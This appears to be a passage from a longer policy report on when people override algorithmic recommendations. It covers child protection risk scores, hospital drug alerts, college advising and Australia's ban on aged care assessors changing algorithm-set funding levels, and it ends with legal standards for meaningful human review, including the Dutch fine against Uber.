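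The gap could have narrowed because workers overlooked children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how often a child in a closed report went into foster care within six months. That rate fell by 22% for white children and 11% for black children. Foster care is an imperfect measure of danger, partly because the county can act only if it hears about the child again, but there is no sign in these figures that the county became less careful.

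### A randomized trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare periods or estimate what a tool would have done alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports an experiment in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. A computer assigned 4,681 children, by household, to one of two groups. For one group only, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

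The score summarised the family's history with child protection, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. It left out the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore score low even if the caller described sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the workers never saw. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 for the others. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index that combined six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). About 0.6% of these children were among the 1% with the most harm overall, compared with 1.5% of the others, but the researchers had not planned that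 comparison in advance.

Teams achieved this without investigating more families, and without investigating high scorers more often. They chose different children at each level of risk:

- Children whom they decided not to investigate had less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those whom teams without the score had left alone.
- Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.
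- Among children with a score of 20 whom nobody investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above when they could.

Teams with the score were 4.1 points more likely to write about siblings or custody in their notes, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that a ready summary of a family's past left workers more time to think about what had changed. They could not rule out that seeing any number on the screen, high or low, would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

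The trial shows that teams did better when they could use a score as they saw fit than when they had no score. No group had to follow the algorithm, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate how full compliance would have compared. They ranked the children by score, supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%, and made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score still did slightly better at realistic values, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates of racial gaps are also uncertain, since only 170 of the children were black.

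### Explaining away a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of recorded meetings about 207 reports in a second Colorado county, Douglas, where some teams had a similar tool. Those teams were supposed to reach a view before opening the score, like the participants in the experiments who judged a case before seeing the AI's verdict.

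The scores changed only two decisions. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and took another look at some cuts the team could not explain. In the other cases, when the score agreed with the team, the workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted them, they looked for a reason it was wrong.

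Many of the workers' reasons for overriding the tool were sensible. They closed one report with a score of 19 because the county had already looked into the old concerns behind it. They also knew whether a caller was reliable, and whether a parent was already seeing a counsellor. But they had little idea how the tool worked, and often talked as if parents' criminal records raised the score, although the tool did not use those records. An official who misunderstands a policy like this can give a convincing reason for almost any override.

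These transcripts seem to contradict the trial, where the score improved decisions. Timing could explain some of the difference. In the trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deciding, so it could shape the discussion. In Douglas County, the team saw it after it had already decided. No study has compared the two timings in child protection, and it is unclear from the transcripts whether the workers who kept to their decisions were right.

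### Drug safety alerts

Doctors override computers far more often than hotline workers do. When a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, a rule in the hospital's ordering software may trigger a warning about bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order or dismiss the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies by Poly and colleagues, found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Expert reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

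So wide a range says little about any one hospital, and much of the variation comes from the type of alert. Nanji, Seger and colleagues examined three years of alerts at a large US teaching hospital in *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (2018). Doctors overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of alert in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate:

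| What the alert warned about | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2.2% |

Doctors improved on the duplicate and allergy rules, where most of their overrides were right, but they did worse than the age and kidney rules. A hospital that looked only at the average of 60% might leave all five rules unchanged. It would do better to rewrite the duplicate rule, which is nearly always wrong when doctors override it, and to make the kidney alert harder to dismiss.

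In these studies, experts judged whether an override was appropriate by reading the record later, but their judgments correspond to what happens to patients. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Wong, Amato and colleagues reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed about 3 in every 100 appropriate overrides and 16 or 17 in 100 inappropriate ones.

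Hospitals can also interrupt doctors less. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two US hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One interrupted the doctor for every interaction on the list. The other blocked the most dangerous orders, interrupted the doctor for a middle group, and displayed minor interactions without interrupting. Doctors heeded 29% of the middle group of alerts at the second hospital, compared with 10% at the first. For the most dangerous interactions, they heeded 100% at the second hospital, because it blocked those orders, and 34% at the first. The results are consistent with alert fatigue, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways and doctors at the second still didn't heed most of the middle group of alerts.

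### What college advisers know that the records do not

College advisers hear from students, much as child protection workers hear from callers. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) investigated whether advisers at Georgia State University use what students tell them. The university had taken part in a randomized trial in which software flagged students at risk of failing and specially trained advisers decided how to help. After six years, students in the programme had a graduation rate 7% higher than the others. But the programme combined the software with more intensive advising and smaller caseloads, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the advisers' judgment.

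The advisers recorded each meeting and picked what they had done from a list of 20 actions, such as recommending a schedule or warning a student about slow progress. Schechtman and colleagues used these records in a test with four steps:

1. Pair students who looked nearly identical in the university's data when they enrolled, with similar school grades and family finances, for example.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the actions that their advisers took.
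3. Measure how well the actions now match the students' later grades, or whether they re-enrolled.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and compare the results with the real record.

If advisers acted only on the enrolment data, swapping should make no difference, because the two students in a pair are alike in everything the advisers used. If the real record matches the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions, the advisers' actions reflect some information beyond the enrolment data. For example, an adviser might have told one student to postpone a maths course because she said she was struggling, and left the other's schedule alone.

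Five of the 20 actions passed the test, and these five made up 67% of all the actions advisers took. Three of them were associated with worse outcomes. The advice may have done harm, but more probably advisers gave it to students who were already in trouble. The advisers' notes support this explanation; for example, one adviser had contacted a student who had nowhere permanent to live.

The 67% result is weaker evidence of expertise than it appears. Schechtman and colleagues prove that such records can never establish that someone chose an action expertly, because a skilled adviser and an unskilled one can leave identical data. For example, students who plan to return next year tend to ask for a schedule, so recommending one is associated with re-enrolment even if the advice was useless. Passing the test is necessary for expertise, under a standard technical assumption, but not sufficient.

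Another difficulty is that the test matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled. An adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades would therefore appear to have special knowledge, although a computer could have used those grades too. One of the five actions was asking a student to make an appointment, and about two-thirds of the reasons advisers gave for it in their notes were that the student had missed appointments or otherwise failed to engage. Software could track much of that, but a student's health problem or a father's pressure to attend college would be much harder to record.

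The researchers also had no access to the software's risk scores, so they could not count how often advisers disagreed with it or how often those advisers were right. The study shows what an adviser might add to an algorithm, but it does not measure how accurate their overrides were.

### Why some overrides may go better

The best-supported explanation for the better decisions is that the people making them had extra information. The better bail judges also seemed to use facts the algorithm lacked, and the Colorado score left out the new allegation on purpose. A direct test at Georgia State found signs of such information. But no study has given some workers the extra facts and withheld them from others, so nobody has shown that the information caused the better decisions.

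De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's workers coped with wrong scores because they could still open the original records, which clearly showed the missing history. This is conjecture, based partly on conversations with county staff. The tool did not display the facts behind a score. If it had, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The second possibility is a serious one, because people in the apartment-price experiment who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. Drug alerts suggest that how easily a person can check a rule also matters. A doctor usually knows at a glance whether a second prescription is intentional, but has to look up test results to judge a warning about kidneys. This is also a guess, since the study of alert types did not test it.

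Feedback probably does not explain the hotline results. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's call screeners never learned what happened to the families, whether or not anyone investigated. The screeners did have experience making decisions without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. Their study did not compare the two groups, though that would be a simple way to find out.

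Workload is another plausible explanation, but it is mostly untested. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, while the bail hearings lasted less than five. Georgia State gave each adviser in the programme about 150 students, half its usual number, and several of the other universities in the trial struggled to keep caseloads that low. None of them saw significant benefits, but they also had trouble with other parts of the programme. In the Colorado trial, larger teams seemed to gain somewhat more from the score, but the difference could be due to chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. The comparison of the two hospitals comes closest to testing the effect of workload, but it varied the number of interruptions, not the time doctors had.

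The grant office could test one of these explanations itself by showing half of its officials each applicant's payslips and letters beside the tree's answers, and the other half only the answers, with the documents a few clicks away. A panel could then review a sample of overrides from each group and some decisions that the officials did not override.

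## How Australia barred aged care assessors from overriding an algorithm

The hotline workers, doctors and advisers could all override their software's recommendations. Australia has removed this power from the assessors who interview older people about care at home. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that assessors fill in, has set each person's level of government funding. Assessors cannot change that level, even if it seems clinically wrong. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law show how officials introduced the ban and what they told assessors.

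### From an interview to a funding level

The money comes from the Support at Home programme. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) lists eight levels for ongoing services, each with a quarterly budget, and three short-term classifications, including one for people in their last three months of life. According to *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care, annual budgets as of 1 November 2025 range from $10,731 at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8. The steps between levels are large. Level 4 provides $29,696 a year, which is $7,730 more than level 3, and level 5 provides $10,001 more than level 4.

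An assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and uses one or more of 11 standard clinical tools where the answers call for them. The algorithm then assigns a Support at Home level, places the person in a separate home support programme, or finds them ineligible for ongoing help. The department's papers describe three layers:

1. what the person can and cannot do;
2. how well the person's current help meets those needs;
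3. "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

Suppose two men need help to shower and have no one to provide it. The first two layers would treat them alike, but the third could put one on a higher level because another condition complicates his care.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third. These equations give each fact a weight and add up the results, much like a points score. An assessor could therefore follow a case through the first two layers but not work out the level. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" because independent experts could examine it. That may well be true, but it did not help an assessor who had no access to the equations.

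The department also insists that the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not artificial intelligence. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* calls this distinction irrelevant. A family trying to understand a refusal cannot see the weights, so it matters little to them whether a person or a program chose those weights.

On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce the algorithm's results. The department could find out by giving an outside team a hundred anonymous questionnaires and checking whether the team arrives at the same levels as the algorithm.

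Even if it did, the levels could still be wrong. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts estimated how much support people would need from their answers. It says no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. It also warns that errors in the 11 tools compound. This is possible, but the errors can also cancel out, and an assessor may need only one or two of the tools. The lack of outcome studies is more serious, because without them neither the department nor its critics can say how often the algorithm gets the level right.

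### The instruction of October 2025

The aged care news site HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 had told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's result. The software had buttons for doing so. By mid-October, officials were working on new wording. Under the new Aged Care Act, an official called an assessment delegate formally decides the level but must follow the criteria in the Rules. The department concluded that these criteria allowed only the ongoing level that the tool produced. It planned to announce a revised manual on 31 October, the day before the new system started, and prepared talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations.

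| Part of the assessment | Could the assessor change it? |
|---|---|
| Answers in the questionnaire | Yes |
| Short-term care, such as restorative or end-of-life care | Yes, by overriding the tool and giving a reason |
| Residential care | Yes, if the assessor was not also recommending ongoing home support |
| Level of ongoing home support, for example from 3 to 4 | No |

The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted pathways. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations through contract management, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. An assessor who moved someone from level 3 to level 4 would be breaking an instruction, even if the software allowed it.

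The department prepared a response to the objection that the change removes clinical judgement, saying that assessors still use their judgement when they choose the clinical tools and fill in the questionnaire. When asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, the department said they could not, but should consider tools suited to the person's culture. In both answers, assessors use their judgement before the algorithm produces a result. An assessor can decide how to measure a woman's memory, for example, but cannot raise the resulting level if it seems too low for her.

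### A review that expected a person to decide

The department's main evidence for the algorithm is a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether these data were good enough to build a classification system, and the released papers include Taylor Fry's review.

Taylor Fry expected the system to operate alongside funding assessments at first. It called the option of a human making the final funding decision "an important consideration in our review and limitation of our opinion". The review did not assess whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. The firm also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

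The reviewers also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Small numbers matter most for unusual combinations of problems. If depression and urinary incontinence were unrelated, for example, at most about 20 of the 22,002 people would have completed both scales, too few to show reliably how much support such people need. An experienced assessor might have more information.

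The department may have filled these gaps later. It told the Ombudsman that it had drawn on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to change the algorithm. But Taylor Fry's opinion cannot support the ban, because the consultancy never considered a system without a human decision-maker.

The size of the trial also does little to show whether the levels are right. In its prepared answers, the department cited the 22,000 assessments when asked how it knew that the algorithm would produce the correct result. Those assessments supplied the data for building the algorithm, so a fair test would need new cases with levels that experts had set independently. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that a Senate hearing was later told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. That statement and the department's account could both be true if the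 2023 trial tested the questions but not the algorithm's decisions.

### Corrections and requests for review

Someone who receives the wrong level has two main remedies. If the assessment contains an error, a delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The older person or a registered supporter also has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider the level.

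Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in 2024–25. If the count runs to early June, requests rose from about 14 a month to about 140. The ban on overrides is only one possible cause. The law, the programme and the funding levels all changed on the same day, and news coverage probably made more people aware that they could request a review.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests:

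| Result | Requests | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not in any reported category | 65 | 11% |

The four reported categories add up to 541, so 65 results are missing. The department changed the decision in 59% of the 224 requests that ended with a decision changed or affirmed. That share would be 46% if it affirmed all 65 of the missing decisions and 68% if it changed them all.

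These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think their level is too low and have little reason to complain when they get more funding than they need. If assessments continued at the pace of 2024–25, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request. Some of the people who didn't ask were surely content with their level, but others may have been too ill to write a letter or may not have known that they had only 28 days to do so.

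The figures also do not show why the department changed a decision. The assessor may have recorded a wrong answer, or the answers may have been right and the level unsuitable. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have received a corrected assessment and others may have given up. If the department published the reason for each change, outsiders could tell whether most of the problems came from the interviews or from the algorithm.

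### Why the department wants one rule for everyone

The department argues that the algorithm gives the same funding to people with similar needs. Without it, a woman with a generous assessor could get level 5 while her neighbour with the same difficulties gets level 4. The department also says that funding is limited. Costs would rise by $7.7 million a year for every 1,000 people assessors moved from level 3 to level 4. If the budget did not grow, other people would have to wait longer or receive less.

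This is a reasonable concern, especially as overrides often go mostly in one direction. When US probation officers overrode a risk level, they raised it about 99% of the time. Aged care assessors would have different motives, but they might also lean one way, because they meet the person who needs help and not the people further down the waiting list. The records from bail and probation also give the department some reason to doubt that overrides would make the levels more accurate.

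However, the algorithm can treat people consistently only if assessors record their needs consistently. One assessor might record that a man can dress himself, while another notices that it takes him forty minutes and records that he needs help. The algorithm would then give the same man different levels. It also uses only the information that the questionnaire covers. Assessors may well know other relevant facts, as the child protection workers in Colorado did, and a ban on overrides then stops them from using those facts.

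### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, its main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

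The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry into an unlawful scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients without human involvement in individual cases. One was that people should be able to have automated decisions reviewed and explained plainly, and that the government should publish the rules and algorithms it uses. The other was that the government should put a body in charge of monitoring and auditing such decisions.

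Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the assessment tool to Robodebt. The two are more alike in their lack of explanation than in their process. An aged care assessor interviews each person and may notice that a result is wrong, whereas Robodebt often had nobody in that position. But the assessor can do little about the error unless one of the answers is wrong.

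The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's levels were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong result, so its finding of unreasonable administration does not show that the algorithm is inaccurate. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones in its defence, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

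Some of the most upsetting cases concern people's priority for Support at Home, which a separate algorithm sets. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes people in their nineties who learned that they could wait a year for care, and a man of 91 who died during a ten-month wait. Letting assessors change the funding level would not have moved these people up the queue, so a reform should cover both funding and priority.

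The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second ground is very broad, since almost anyone would be better off with more care. A delegate who applied it generously could raise nearly every level, which would justify the department's concern about cost. The first ground would be easier to limit, especially if the delegate had to name the need that the tool had missed.

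### What the government and parliament have proposed

The department only noted that recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. According to Liao, assessors can use this process to change the information in the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. HelloCare reported in June that the government had also changed how assessment errors could be corrected, a change HelloCare considered inadequate.

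On 3 June the government changed the rule itself for one group, people with motor neurone disease. It announced a priority pathway for them because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed care. The pathway helps everyone with that diagnosis, whether or not their assessor would have asked for an override, but it doesn't help people with other diseases that progress as fast.

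Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong could get a new assessment. The bill was before the Senate when Liao wrote about it. According to the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has since passed it and the government is blocking it in the lower house. A campaign page is not the best source on a bill's progress, but a Senate committee was still asking for the law to be changed in late November.

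The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour. The old system placed the partner on level 3 of 4, but a reassessment changed this to level 3 of 8, and the couple now struggle to pay for physiotherapy. The petition also mentions that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already found they needed. These people died before the ban, and overriding their funding level would not have shortened their wait.

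The Senate committee published its interim report in November 2026. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their services, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the legislation changed immediately, and adds that letting clinicians override the algorithm would not fix its flaws.

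The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027. How much the January route helps will depend on whether its reviewers can set a different level or only recheck the answers.

### Whether corrections and reviews can replace overrides

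Correcting an answer, reviewing a decision later and overriding it on the spot solve different problems. Imagine three people whom the tool has placed on level 3, although they need level 4:

- Anna's assessor recorded by mistake that she can shower alone. Correcting the answer and running the algorithm again may solve the problem, and it leaves an accurate record.
- Ben's answers are all correct, but his care takes longer for a reason that no question covers. There is nothing to correct. An assessor with the power to override could give him level 4.
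- Carol's answers are also correct, but the algorithm gives too little weight to a condition that she shares with thousands of others. An override would help her, while the others would depend on their own assessors. The department should change the weight.

A later review would help Anna, though more slowly than a correction. It might not help Ben or Carol at all. The department told assessors that the Rules do not allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level different from the tool's. If the same rules bind the officials who review decisions, which seems likely, they can change the answers but must then accept whatever level the algorithm produces, so a right to review is a poor substitute for an override.

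Reviews also take time. A person who should be on level 4 misses out on about $640 of care for each month they spend on level 3, unless the department makes up the difference later. A new assessment may be no faster than a review. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. That queue would grow if thousands of people used the bill's right to a new assessment.

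Assessors who can change the answers but not the result may also be tempted to enter false answers. Ben's assessor could falsely record that he needs help with dressing because that might produce level 4. Researchers had the same worry about probation officers who could not override. A false answer would get Ben the right funding, but it would mislead his care provider and make the algorithm appear to work well when the department monitored its results. An open override with a written reason would show the department which question was missing.

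The Australian case cannot show whether assessors' overrides would have been right more often than wrong, because every assessor lost the power on the same day and no independent panel has checked the algorithm's levels. The review due in 2027 could begin to test this with a random sample of 400 assessments, including ones that nobody complained about. A second assessor would interview each person and choose a level before seeing the algorithm's, and a panel would settle the disagreements. If the algorithm was wrong in 10% of cases, the sample would estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. It would also find people whose funding was too high, who are almost entirely missing from the requests for review.

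## What the law counts as human intervention

Australian aged care assessors interview each person but cannot change the funding level that an algorithm sets. British law would probably count such a decision as solely automated. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the British data protection regulator, says that a decision can still be automated when a person enters the data. This matters because some laws restrict decisions that no person has really taken part in, and others give extra rights to the people who receive such decisions.

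### Four laws on human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has a right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a city office that relies on a statute has to check that statute for the applicant's right to a review.

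The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions by computer alone if they provide the safeguards in a new Article 22C. They must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

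The British rules apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. A minister can settle by regulation what counts as meaningful. For the intelligence services, the same Act requires only "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", a much weaker test that would be met even if an officer approved every result unread.

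Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. High-risk systems include many of those used for credit scoring and public benefits. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit.

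California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when deciding to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the result.

| | Who acts | What they must be able to do | When | With what information |
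|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | someone at the organisation | intervene in the decision | when the affected person asks | the person's point of view |
| UK, Article 22C | someone at the organisation | intervene in the decision | when the affected person asks | the person's comments; the person also gets information about the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | overseers whom the organisation appoints | disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | while the system is in use | enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
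| California, SB 947 | a person whom the employer directs | corroborate the output or reject it | before the employer uses it to discipline or dismiss | the system's data, or other evidence such as personnel files |

Only Article 14 explicitly provides a power to reverse the result. It gives that power to the overseer, but does not entitle an applicant to demand that anyone use it. The two data protection laws use the term "human intervention" without specifying what the person must be able to do. European guidance, which the ICO has quoted, requires a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision.

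### California's rule on corroboration

Under California's SB 947, an employer may not use the software's output if the reviewer finds nothing to support it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A grant official who looks for mistakes, by contrast, lets the tree's decision stand if nothing seems wrong. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer for being idle for 90 minutes a day. If the idle time is the main reason and the supervisor cannot corroborate it, the company cannot dismiss her on the software's recommendation.

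The law allows the reviewer to corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner recorded the packer as idle, the supervisor will find the same idle time in the log, and the recommendation will seem to be confirmed. The statute lists better evidence, including examples of the employee's work and interviews with witnesses, but does not require the reviewer to use any of it. An employer that wanted a real check would require at least one source that the software had not used.

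If the company dismisses the packer, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the software and that a person corroborated the output, and it must tell her whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of her own data, but the law does not give her a second review. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), one earlier version would have given workers a copy of their data from the past 12 months, and another would have let them sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

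Employers still have a reason to keep good records, because once the evidence shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a careful review costs $40 in a manager's time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 8%. The law also allows claims for punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which can add to the employer's cost.

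### When a person's involvement is meaningful

The ICO's draft guidance describes a reviewer who considers the relevant facts, understands the system's limits and has the authority to change the decision. The reviewer has to check every decision before the organisation applies it, so checking a sample is not enough. Helping to design the system does not count either, because designers work long before anyone knows whose case the system will decide.

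Suppose the grant office refers leaves C and D to caseworkers, who interview the applicants and decide. Those 250 decisions involve a person, but the 750 at leaves A and B do not, even if caseworkers check a tenth of them to see how well the tree is working. To make them human decisions, officials would have to study all 750 files before the letters go out, which would take 250 hours at twenty minutes each. The office could instead let the tree decide and offer the Article 22C safeguards. If 50 of the 500 people refused at leaf A asked for a review, the reviews would take about 17 hours.

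The British rules allow either approach, but it is easier than both to leave the decisions to the software and claim that a person makes them. The ICO found something close to this when it asked employers about recruitment software. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the software only supported their hiring managers. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them.

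The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although a manager clicked the button. A single recruitment process can therefore give successful candidates a human decision and unsuccessful ones an automated decision, even though the unsuccessful ones have more reason to want a person's attention. The ICO also cites an industry survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely, without even a manager's click.

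An organisation can often detect a nominal review from its own records. If a grant official approves 500 refusals in four hours, they have spent less than 30 seconds on each on average, which is too little time to read a set of payslips.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives more detail than the Act on reviews that people request. The reviewer should see all the facts the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. It should also explain the particular decision rather than repeat a general description of its software, and be able to produce an audit trail of the key decision points. The path through a decision tree is already such a trail, but an office that used hundreds of trees at once would need another way to explain a refusal.

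The guidance also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty. The guidance remains provisional. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had told them too little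 about how these decisions worked.

Uber maintains that people did review its decisions. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies included human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without a human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings.

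The first part of this defence does not answer the charge, because a person who reviews a permanent deactivation played no part in the earlier suspension, and the suspensions were among the decisions that the authority found unlawful. Drivers lose income while they are suspended, even if they can complain later. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions counted as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

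Uber and the authority disagree about what happened when drivers were permanently deactivated for low ratings. Uber has appealed, and the courts had not made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers Uber's systems suspended for suspected fraud.

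In an earlier case, Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each one by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that these reviews were symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Nobody had spoken to the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a suspended driver and then decided whether to make the suspension permanent. A log of the accounts the team had restored, with reasons, would have been much better evidence than a description of its duties.

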